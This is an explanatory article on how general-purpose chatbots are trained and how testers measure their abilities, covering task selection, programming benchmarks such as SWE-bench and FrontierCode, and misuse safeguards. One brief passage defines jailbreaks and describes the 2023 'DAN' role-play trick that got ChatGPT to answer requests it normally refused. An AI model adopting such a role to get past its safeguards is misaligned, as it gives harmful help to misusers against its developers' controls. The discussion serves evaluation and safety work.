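# Measuring what general-purpose chatbots can do and preventing their misuse

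## What a general-purpose chatbot is and why it is hard to test

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system that attempts any task a user can put into words. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. People use it to write and debug programs, translate and summarise documents, draft essays and operate other software. A single model, a very large set of numbers used to turn incoming text into outgoing text, does nearly all of this work, rather than a separate part built for each job.

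Anyone who releases, buys or regulates a general-purpose chatbot needs to know what it can do and how to keep people from using it to cause harm. Both were easier to work out when an AI system had one purpose.

### How one model comes to do many tasks

To begin training, the developer collects an enormous amount of writing and has the model predict it one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's numbers to make the correct token more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the correct answer. Researchers call this self-supervision.

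The exercise covers a wide range of tasks because the text includes almost everything people write down. The next line of a program depends on how programming works, the next line of a play depends on who is speaking, and the next line in a saved log from a computer terminal (a window in which a user types commands) depends on what the machine would have printed. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the breadth of these models to the internal representation of words that such training produces, which the model can use for tasks on which nobody trained it. The paper leaves open whether this representation amounts to a grasp of meaning.

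*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a sense of the scale. The team trained the largest of the report's six models to predict 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. They then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of AI systems working through tasks step by step, and increased the amount of text it can take in at once to 512,000 tokens.

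At this point the model continues text but isn't necessarily helpful. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. Developers correct this in two ways. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on demonstrations of the behaviour they want. For the original ChatGPT, human trainers wrote both sides of sample conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI had people rank answers, then trained a second model to imitate the rankings. The K2 Team had its model work with a sandbox (a real computer environment cut off from other systems), a search engine or a simulated user, among other environments, and used an automatic verifier to score the outcome. It trained five specialist models this way, for subjects such as search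 and scientific reasoning, merged them into one, and fine-tuned the result on whatever it still did badly.

Finally, the software around the model, known as the harness, lets it use tools. The harness passes the user's words to the model, detects when the model's output calls for a search or a program run, carries that out, and feeds the result back as more text. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) call a language model with no interface an "inert matrix" and note that a web search or a calculator lets it do things it could not do before. The chatbot a user meets is therefore a model plus a harness, and any test score measures the two together.

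### Running, simulating and role-playing

Suppose a user asks how many prime numbers there are below 1,000. The chatbot writes a short program to count them, the harness runs the program in a sandbox, and the chatbot reports the result, 168.

Now suppose the user asks the chatbot to act as a computer terminal, as a well-known demonstration did in 2022, and types the command that would run the same program. The chatbot imitates the terminal's output, but no program runs, so it may write 168 or 172. If the user asks for a list of files, the chatbot will list files on a disk that does not exist. Such a simulated system still has a state, meaning the facts that later responses must be consistent with. For example, a file the user deleted two commands ago should stay deleted.

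A user might also ask the chatbot to play a ship's captain in 1750 and then put the question to him. In a good reply, the captain might say he doesn't know or care and order the user off his deck.

All of this appears on the screen as text, but what counts as a right answer differs. The program has to produce the true number, the imitation terminal has to match what a real machine would have printed, and the captain has to sound like himself. A tester who marks the captain down for not knowing 168 has misunderstood the task. The differences also matter for misuse. A program that really runs can do damage immediately. An imaginary terminal can't do that, but it may display code that works when somebody copies it out and runs it, and a character may say things that the chatbot would decline to write in its own voice.

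### What a tumour detector has that a chatbot lacks

A system that flags tumours in medical scans has only one task. Its developer trains it on scans that doctors have labelled and keeps back 1,000 of them for testing, 100 of which show a tumour. If the system flags 90 of those 100 scans and 45 of the 900 healthy ones, it finds 90% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients. A hospital can learn a great deal from those two numbers if its patients and scanners resemble the ones in the test.

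Wang and colleagues describe what regulators came to expect from tests of task-specific systems like the tumour detector (their examples are hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening). A test should be targeted, measuring behaviour against the system's defined objective; well-scoped, covering enough of the intended uses; and reproducible, so that independent evaluators reach consistent results. The detector's test does well on all three criteria, because the system's objective is to find tumours, its only input is a scan, and anyone with the same 1,000 scans can repeat the calculation.

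A chatbot has no clear target to test against. It was trained to predict text, but customers don't care how well it does that. Testers instead measure general abilities, such as reasoning or language understanding, with specially written questions that are typically multiple-choice or yes-or-no. Wang and colleagues consider the link between those abilities and performance on a real job "often quite tenuous".

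Testing every use is also impractical. A tester who lists 200 kinds of task, in 10 languages and at 5 levels of difficulty, has 10,000 combinations. At 100 questions each, that makes a million answers to mark, and the list still omits every task the tester didn't think of. The tester can't safely test a few combinations and assume the rest, because chatbots' abilities are uneven. A person who can do a hard task can usually do an easy one, but heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific review, describes general-purpose models that excelled in complex settings and then failed to count objects. Particular failures like this go out of date quickly as models improve.

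Wang and colleagues think reproducibility is also lost, because prompts, fine-tuning and other adaptations can make the same model behave in markedly different ways. This seems slightly too strong. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the background conditions of a test: how the tester reaches the model, its settings, its tools, and its budget of tokens or queries. A tester who fixes these, along with the model version and the prompts, can rerun a large test and expect a similar score. But that score holds only for one set-up, and because the model has so many uses, the next company to use it will have a different one. Open-ended tasks are also harder to score consistently, since two people marking a short story will disagree far more than two people checking a count of primes.

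The breadth of a general-purpose chatbot's uses leaves testers without a specific task to test against, makes full coverage unachievable and makes results harder to repeat. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that law should mostly regulate uses of AI rather than models. They criticise California's S.B. 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, because harm depends on who uses the model and how. It does, but a developer has to decide whether to release a finished model before most of its uses exist. The paper does accept rules based on a model's technical properties where use-based rules are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Help with chemical or biological weapons, which the paper discusses as a worry specific to general-purpose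 AI, seems the clearest candidate for such rules.

### How European law defines the general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth. According to the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, such a model shows "significant generality" and can competently carry out "a wide range of distinct tasks", however its provider puts it on the market, and other companies can build it into a variety of systems and applications. The definition mentions large-scale self-supervised training as a typical case and excludes models still in research or prototyping. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July 2026 changes did not alter this wording.

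The Act gives no measure of how much generality is "significant". The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the amount of computing power used in training as a stand-in, because the Commission decided that a precise list of required capabilities was not feasible. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions above and below the threshold. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its training took ten times the threshold.

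The K2-Horizon family shows how rough the proxy is. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per token for each active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses to process that token). The largest model uses about 23.6 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 24 times the threshold. The smallest, meant for phones, has about 0.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 5.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3 × 10²² operations, well below the threshold, not counting the computing used to prepare its data. Yet the team trained this small model in mathematics, coding, science and instruction following. Only a test could show whether it performs "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently.

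Burden and colleagues identify four questions that the definition leaves open and such a test would have to settle: which domains of ability to examine, how to test each one, what counts as competent performance, and how wide a range is wide enough. They start from 14 domains and pick four as most relevant, while granting that another selection might be defensible. They propose measuring competence by comparison with people, so that a level-3 task is one that about 1 person in 1,000 can do. This is hard to apply at the top of the scale, because confirming that about 1 person in 100,000 can do a task would naively take around 100,000 test-takers. They leave policy-makers to decide how wide the range must be.

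This vagueness may be tolerable in law, since any sensible definition would cover the big commercial chatbots. It is more of a problem for measurement, because two careful testers could apply the same definition to the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies.

### The tester's vocabulary and the order of work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 100 programming exercises with automatic checks that decide whether each program works. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If solutions to the 100 exercises have been on the web for years, the chatbot's training data probably contained them, and a score of 95 may reflect memorization more than programming skill.

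Elicitation is the work of choosing prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. A model might solve 60 of the exercises in one attempt, but 80 when it can run its code, read the error messages and try again. The 80 is closer to its capability, which means what it can do under good conditions. Someone worried about misuse wants the higher figure, because a determined misuser will make the same effort. The harness can also distort the result. The K2 Team found that its merged model had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats and fine-tuned it further to fix this. An outside tester who used one of those formats could easily have mistaken a formatting failure for a lack of ability.

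Automatic checks can't help testers decide whether a chatbot playing a sea captain stayed in character for thirty messages. Testers often use a model judge instead, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. Carro and colleagues advise against a judge from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to favour their own output.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model's abilities for harm, such as a separate program that screens requests and blocks those about building weapons. Many requests are harder to sort because the knowledge involved is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. An explanation of a known software flaw can help an administrator repair it, or help an intruder exploit it where it hasn't been repaired. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent.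 In an early example from 2023, users asked ChatGPT to play a character named DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who would answer requests that ChatGPT normally refused. This jailbreak exploited the same skill that a role-play test rewards.

A general-purpose chatbot has no built-in target, so the tester must first choose tasks and decide what a result will mean. Programming is the natural first subject, since a computer can check most of the answers. Simulated computers come next, where it can check some of them, and then role-play, where scoring depends mostly on judgement. The tester can then combine the scores into a summary of how broad the chatbot's abilities are and look for what the scores miss. To prevent misuse, developers first decide which uses count as harmful, so they know what their safeguards should prevent. They then build safeguards in layers, deal with harmful requests disguised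 as fiction or simulation, and attack their own defences to find out whether they work.

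## Choosing which tasks to test

Changing the tasks in a benchmark can erase one model's lead over another. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which combines test scores into an index of AI models, revised the index three times in about a week in September 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 on the first version. Four days later the company added tests and removed one that had become too easy, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days after that it added tests of terminal work and business automation, and the models tied at 53.

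Testers usually draw their tasks from one of five sources: records of what people ask for, lists of occupations, theories of human mental ability, exams, or an open call for contributions.

### Records of real use

The requests people already make are an obvious source of test tasks. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and mid-2025. They excluded users who gave their age as under 18, had opted out of sharing data for training or weren't logged in. A language model sorted each message into one of 24 categories, and no researcher read the messages. The model used up to ten earlier messages as context, since a message like "10 more" is unclear by itself. The team checked this sorting against human judgement on a public set of conversations.

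By mid-2025, three kinds of request made up about 77% of ChatGPT use: practical guidance such as tutoring and how-to advice (29%), writing (24%) and seeking information (24%). Over the whole period, computer programming made up 4.2% and games and role play 0.4%. But ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 0.4% would be roughly 10 million messages of games and role play a day. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they had supplied, so a writing test made up only of new essays would miss most of what people want.

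Usage is very different on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and other users access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and which often have looser content filters, role-play accounted for about 52% of tokens. These labels are rough because an automatic tagger read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt in a small sample, and the role-play category includes everything it tagged as adult content.

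Part of the gap comes from who uses each service, and part from counting tokens instead of messages. Programming requests on OpenRouter often contain more than 20,000 tokens, because users paste in large amounts of code. Suppose 10 requests in 100 are about programming and use 20,000 tokens each, while the other 90 use 2,000 each. Programming is then 10% of requests but 53% of tokens. A tester who wants to know how often users will be satisfied should count requests, though tokens are a better guide to how much computing each kind of task uses.

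OpenAI now publishes a successor to the 2025 study, called Signals, based on a million consumer messages a month. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) gives the shares for September 2026 as 28.1% practical guidance, 21.4% writing and 20.2% seeking information. OpenAI's data dictionary for the series puts programming under technical help, and role-play under self-expression with greetings and personal reflection, so the topic figures don't show either separately. A breakdown of work messages does list programming separately, and Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026) reports that it made up 2.8% of classified work messages in France in the third quarter of 2026. That figure probably understates how much people program with OpenAI's models, because the series leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as OpenAI's *Signals individual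 data* (2026) acknowledges.

Even figures from the same company can differ. The 2025 study put seeking information at 24% of use by mid-2025, while Signals gives 18.3% for June 2025, although both use the same instructions to sort messages. Search Engine Journal found no explanation for the difference in OpenAI's documents. A tester who uses these shares to weight tasks should allow for errors of several percentage points.

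A more serious problem with usage records is that people mostly ask for what they believe a chatbot can do. Multimedia requests, such as making or analysing pictures, were 2% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024. Their share jumped when OpenAI added better image generation in 2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports a share of 7.8% after another upgrade. A test based on the 2024 records would have given these requests almost no weight.

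OpenAI tried to get around this with LifeVal, a test of everyday tasks that it announced in November 2026. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, the company began with national surveys of how people spend their time, then asked about 4,000 people what they wished an assistant could do. About 100 users wrote tasks, such as choosing a kindergarten after a move, and the criteria for marking them. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Asking people what they wish for brings in tasks they have never tried with a chatbot, though these may include tasks they would never hand over to one.

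### Occupations

A tester interested in paid work can instead choose tasks from economically important occupations. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. OpenAI chose sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose occupations within them that consist mainly of knowledge work and account for a lot of total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. The full version has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220.

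Each task asks for something a client or manager might want, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, say which they prefer and justify the choice in writing. The headline score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. At launch in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December. OpenAI has since built a second version around longer projects. In November 2026, its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra.

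These results are impressive, but the original test leaves out a large part of most jobs. It gives the model everything it needs in the prompt and allows one attempt, with no questions and no second draft. The research firm SemiAnalysis built its own test, GDPx, partly in response. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes one task in which the model must search about 2,000 files for the facts of a company takeover. The best model completed only 12% of the work across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. So one test of professional work has models beating or tying experts most of the time, and another has them failing almost everything. Much of the difference probably lies in how much of the job the tester put inside the task. (Some of it has to do with safeguards: SemiAnalysis found that safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity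 and biology.)

GDPval's marking is also noisier than a single percentage suggests. SemiAnalysis points out that human experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons in a subset of tasks.

Occupation lists are an imperfect guide to how people use chatbots. Only 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT messages in September 2026 were about work, and some other uses, such as role-playing a historical character, are part of hardly any occupation. Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of more than 800,000 work messages from American users. It found that 61.5% were generic, such as writing emails or summarising text. Of the rest, 43.5% concerned a task belonging to an occupation other than the user's. A firm that tests a chatbot for its designers only on design tasks would therefore miss much of what they will ask.

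### Human mental abilities

Psychologists have spent about a century giving people batteries of tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned the best-known result of that work, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, into a checklist for machines. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult's cognitive versatility and proficiency. The checklist covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

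Testing a chatbot against a list of abilities can reveal gaps that a record of users' requests would hardly show. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing long-term memories, but few users ask a chatbot to learn their trade over six months, because they know it can't. A list of abilities also doesn't go out of date whenever users' habits change.

The theory describes how abilities cluster in people, but chatbots' abilities are more uneven, so a few visual tasks reveal less about a chatbot than about a person. The ten abilities are also far from what people do with chatbots, since they include neither programming nor role-play. Playing a character takes memory, reasoning and language, but a model that scores well on each may still play one badly.

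Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) go further in *On the Measure of a Model* and propose that we stop trying to measure intelligence. They show that models rank differently on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles often treated as an intelligence test, and on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This supports their proposal less than it seems to, because it shows only that the two tests measure different things, and voters may prefer a charming answer to a correct one. Their case is stronger as practical advice, because someone who wants to know whether a model can summarise documents should test it on that task.

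### Exams and open calls

School and professional exams are easy to use because they come with questions, a marking scheme and often a pass mark. They also allow a comparison with people. When OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam, lawyers knew what passing would mean for a human candidate. But examiners don't test abilities they can take for granted in people, such as remembering last week's meeting or noticing that a client's story has changed, so a chatbot can pass without these abilities.

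Exams also become less useful over time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the top models had little room left to improve. The company also raised the share of its index based on secret questions from 20% to 45%, to make memorised answers less useful.

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of about 2,500 expert-written questions. To try to keep the test difficult for longer, its organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores of 65% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, both using tools. Because of the filter, a score of 65% means that a model can answer 65% of a set of questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong, not that it has mastered 65% of academic knowledge.

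BIG-bench, released in 2022, collected its tasks through an open call. 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, including guessing a film from emoji and finding checkmate in one move. No single team would have thought of all of them, but contributors send in what interests them, so the result isn't a representative sample of anything. HELM, which Stanford researchers released the same year, started from a grid of 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news, and seven measures: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The researchers filled 98 of the 112 cells, and readers could see which ones were empty.

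### How much each group should count

Once the list exists, someone has to decide how much each part of it counts. Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 90% of editing tasks, 70% of factual questions and 20% of debugging tasks, and that these make up 60%, 30% and 10% of its users' requests. Weighted by use, its score is

0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 77%.

Weighted equally, it is (90 + 70 + 20) / 3 = 60%.

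A manager can use the 77% to estimate how often a typical request from these users will succeed. The 60% measures how well the chatbot does across the three kinds of task, regardless of how often people need each one, so it is more useful to a tester judging breadth, or when nobody knows yet who the users will be.

Both scores can change even if the chatbot doesn't. At a software company where 10% of requests are for editing, 30% are factual questions and 60% are for debugging, the use-weighted score would be 42%. The equally weighted score depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. Splitting editing into proofreading and translation, each with a 90% success rate, would raise it to 67.5%. Weighting by use can also give too little weight to tasks the chatbot does badly. Debugging may be only 10% of requests because the chatbot is bad at it and programmers have gone elsewhere. If its success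 rate at debugging rose from 20% to 50%, the use-weighted score would rise by only 3 points.

Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its expected performance over a task environment, written E<sub>t∼Q</sub>[f(t)], where f(t) is the model's score on task t and Q is the probability distribution from which tasks are drawn. The weights in the example are a simple version of Q. The definition doesn't settle how to choose Q, which is the hard part. They call for a sample of tasks that is "diverse and representative", but those two aims conflict in the example. The model scores 77% on a sample that represents the users' requests and 60% on one that gives every kind of task equal weight.

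Existing benchmarks differ in how they weight what they test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Artificial Analysis, in its industry indices, weights each skill by how often it comes up in that industry. SemiAnalysis gives all eleven fields in GDPx equal weight, so a zero in law lowers the overall score as much as a zero in software.

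### From a claim to a task list

Choosing tasks is easier once the tester writes down the claim that the result is supposed to support. A person could check the claim "This chatbot handles written requests from adult visitors to a public library as well as the help desk does" because it specifies the users, the tasks and the standard, whereas "This chatbot is broadly capable" is too vague.

Next the tester defines the range of tasks. The library might list finding books, explaining government forms, improving CVs and fixing printer problems, in each of the three languages its visitors use most. The framework from Carro and colleagues also distinguishes tasks by whether they have a fixed or open set of possible answers, whether they take one step or several, and whether they take one message or a conversation. Staff can draft the list from help-desk records, then add requests that visitors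 have given up making.

Then the tester samples within each group, preferably at random, because people tend to hand-pick tasks that are interesting or easy to mark. Groups don't need to be sampled in proportion to their use. With a budget of 300 tasks, a proportional sample of the earlier editing, factual and debugging groups has 180, 90 and 30 tasks, and the 20% success rate for debugging has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 100 tasks from each group, the margin for debugging falls to about 8 points, while the margin for editing grows only from about 4 to 6. The tester can still apply the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 afterwards.

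Finally, the tester publishes what the test leaves out and why. OpenAI states that GDPval doesn't cover work that develops over several drafts. SemiAnalysis skipped government, real estate and insurance because it expects AI to earn money sooner in other fields. LifeVal is harder to judge because outsiders have neither the full set of tasks nor the scoring code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*. The library could write a two-line note stating that its test leaves out requests from children and role-play. Readers would then know not to expect the score to predict how the chatbot will respond when a ten-year-old asks it to be a pirate.

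## Testing programming

Testers can score most programming tasks automatically by running the program and checking its output. Counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, a common way to score translations, works badly for code. Two correct programs for counting primes may have hardly a line in common, and reversing one "less than" sign in a correct program makes its count wrong while barely changing the text.

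Testers usually check a chatbot's code with unit tests, each a few lines of code that call the program with a known input and compare its output with the right answer. For a function that counts the primes below a given limit, one test might check that a limit of 10 gives 4, and another that 1,000 gives 168. Writing good tests takes skill, but a tester can then mark ten thousand attempts overnight without reading them.

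### Short functions and repeated attempts

OpenAI released HumanEval, the benchmark that made this method standard, in July 2021. Each of its 164 problems gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of its purpose. The model writes the rest, and hidden unit tests check whether the function works. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Codesota's *SWE-bench*, a guide to coding benchmarks, now lists HumanEval as saturated, meaning top scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones.

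More attempts help because the software running a model normally picks each token partly at random, so the model's output varies. Testers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, they collect n attempts at each problem, where n is larger than k, count the c that pass, and calculate how often a random group of k from those n would contain a success. This estimate depends much less on luck than letting the model try each problem only k times and noting whether anything passed.

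There are C(n,k) different groups of k attempts among n. A group without a success must come entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n−c,k) groups like that. The share of groups with no success is therefore C(n−c,k)/C(n,k), which gives

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k).

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5, there are 252 groups of five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

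Calculating the second figure as 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, would be correct if the model's true success rate were exactly 30%, but the tester knows only that 3 out of 10 attempts passed. Over many repeats of the ten-attempt experiment, the formula's results would average out to the true pass@5, while the simpler calculation would come out too low on average. Either one can be far off on a single problem, which is one reason to average over a whole benchmark.

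The 30% matters to someone who will use the first answer, such as a beginner who can't tell working code from broken code. The 92% matters to someone who can recognise a working answer, such as a company with good automatic tests, which can generate five versions and keep one that passes if it is willing to pay for all five. It also matters to an intruder trying to break into a computer system, who needs only one attempt to work.

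Neither figure suits a user who needs the same job done properly every day. In the example, the chance that two randomly chosen attempts both pass is 3/45, or about 7%. Some newer tests measure this kind of reliability. On the spreadsheet test AA-AnalystAgent, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

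### Repairs to real projects

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote, and HumanEval doesn't test that. SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from an issue (a user's report of a bug or missing feature) that the project's programmers have since dealt with. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue.

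One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue is that Django accepts usernames that end with an invisible line break. The human fix replaces one end-of-text symbol with a stricter one in two places. Most of the difficulty is in finding those places among thousands of files and not breaking anything else. The grader runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, along with regression tests, which passed before and should still pass. The model has to pass all the tests without seeing them.

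Some of the original 2,294 tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each task. In August 2024, it published 500 tasks that passed the review under the name SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, developers routinely reported their scores on it when they released models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and recommended that other developers stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tasks it examined were faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. In 59.4% of these tasks, they found faults in the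 tests or the description serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer.

The other reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. The projects are public, and developers train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each task, and all three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of the Django username task, produced the new pattern and the correct line numbers. This test doesn't measure how many points memory added to any model's score, but GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the issue didn't include, and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

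Later scores make OpenAI's case look stronger. The faulty tasks number 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a testing company's results page, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026. To reach that score, the model must have passed 485 tasks, including at least 67 of the faulty ones. Newer models may be better at guessing what a hidden test requires, but memory probably helps too. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed".

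OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark much like the first. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

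### Changes a maintainer would accept

Maintainers, the people in charge of a project, may reject a change even if it passes every test. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that tests AI models, asked four maintainers to review changes that the SWE-bench grader had marked correct, and they would have rejected many of them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means accepting it.) The sample was small, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in three projects. The human fixes in it averaged only about 17 changed lines, and larger changes give a maintainer more to object to.

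FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a model's code change. Its maker, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin. To make the first version, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, using projects they maintain, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). In one task, the model must write a single function for printing warnings and use it wherever the program prints one. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but the maintainer would still reject the change, because if somebody later redirected the function's output, the remaining lines would still go to the old place.

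The grader runs ordinary tests, and it also runs the model's own tests on the original, unrepaired code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. It limits which files the model may change and how much code the model may add. A language model adapts the tests when a valid solution uses different names than the tests expect, and a model judge grades qualities such as readability. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would reject a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution earns the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

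Version 2.0, released in October 2026, keeps most of this and makes the tasks larger. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and that tasks have 43% more blockers. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the program that also exists in a neighbouring part, and a good programmer would fix both. Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0.

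Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 49.1% in November. IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型* gives Anthropic's published comparison, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, so the comparison doesn't include it. The share of Fable 5.2's changes that a maintainer would accept could be higher than 49.1% but not lower, because a rejected solution earns nothing and an accepted one earns at most full marks. For example, a model would score about 49% if 60% of its solutions cleared all the blockers and those solutions earned 82% of the marks on average.

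A programming test's scores can depend more on how it treats partly finished work than on which model takes it. Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities collected 37,463 requests from real programming sessions, looked for cases where users had to repeat themselves or undo the AI's changes, and turned them into 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden criteria. Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the criteria on average but completed only 26.4% of the tasks. If the model had an independent 69.9% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete a task with eight or nine criteria only about 5% of the time, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. It completed 17.9% of the tasks that required changes across a whole project, compared with 41% of local edits based on images, recordings or documents. All these figures would probably be higher on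 ordinary requests, because the researchers chose cases where the AI had caused problems.

### Measuring in hours

In March 2025, METR proposed a measure that helps a manager judge how big a job to give a model, which these percentages don't show. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve puts its chance of success at 50%.

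In a simple version of the curve, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the time the task takes a human. A model with a one-hour horizon then succeeds on 67% of half-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. The horizon measures how long tasks take a human, and the model may finish them far sooner.

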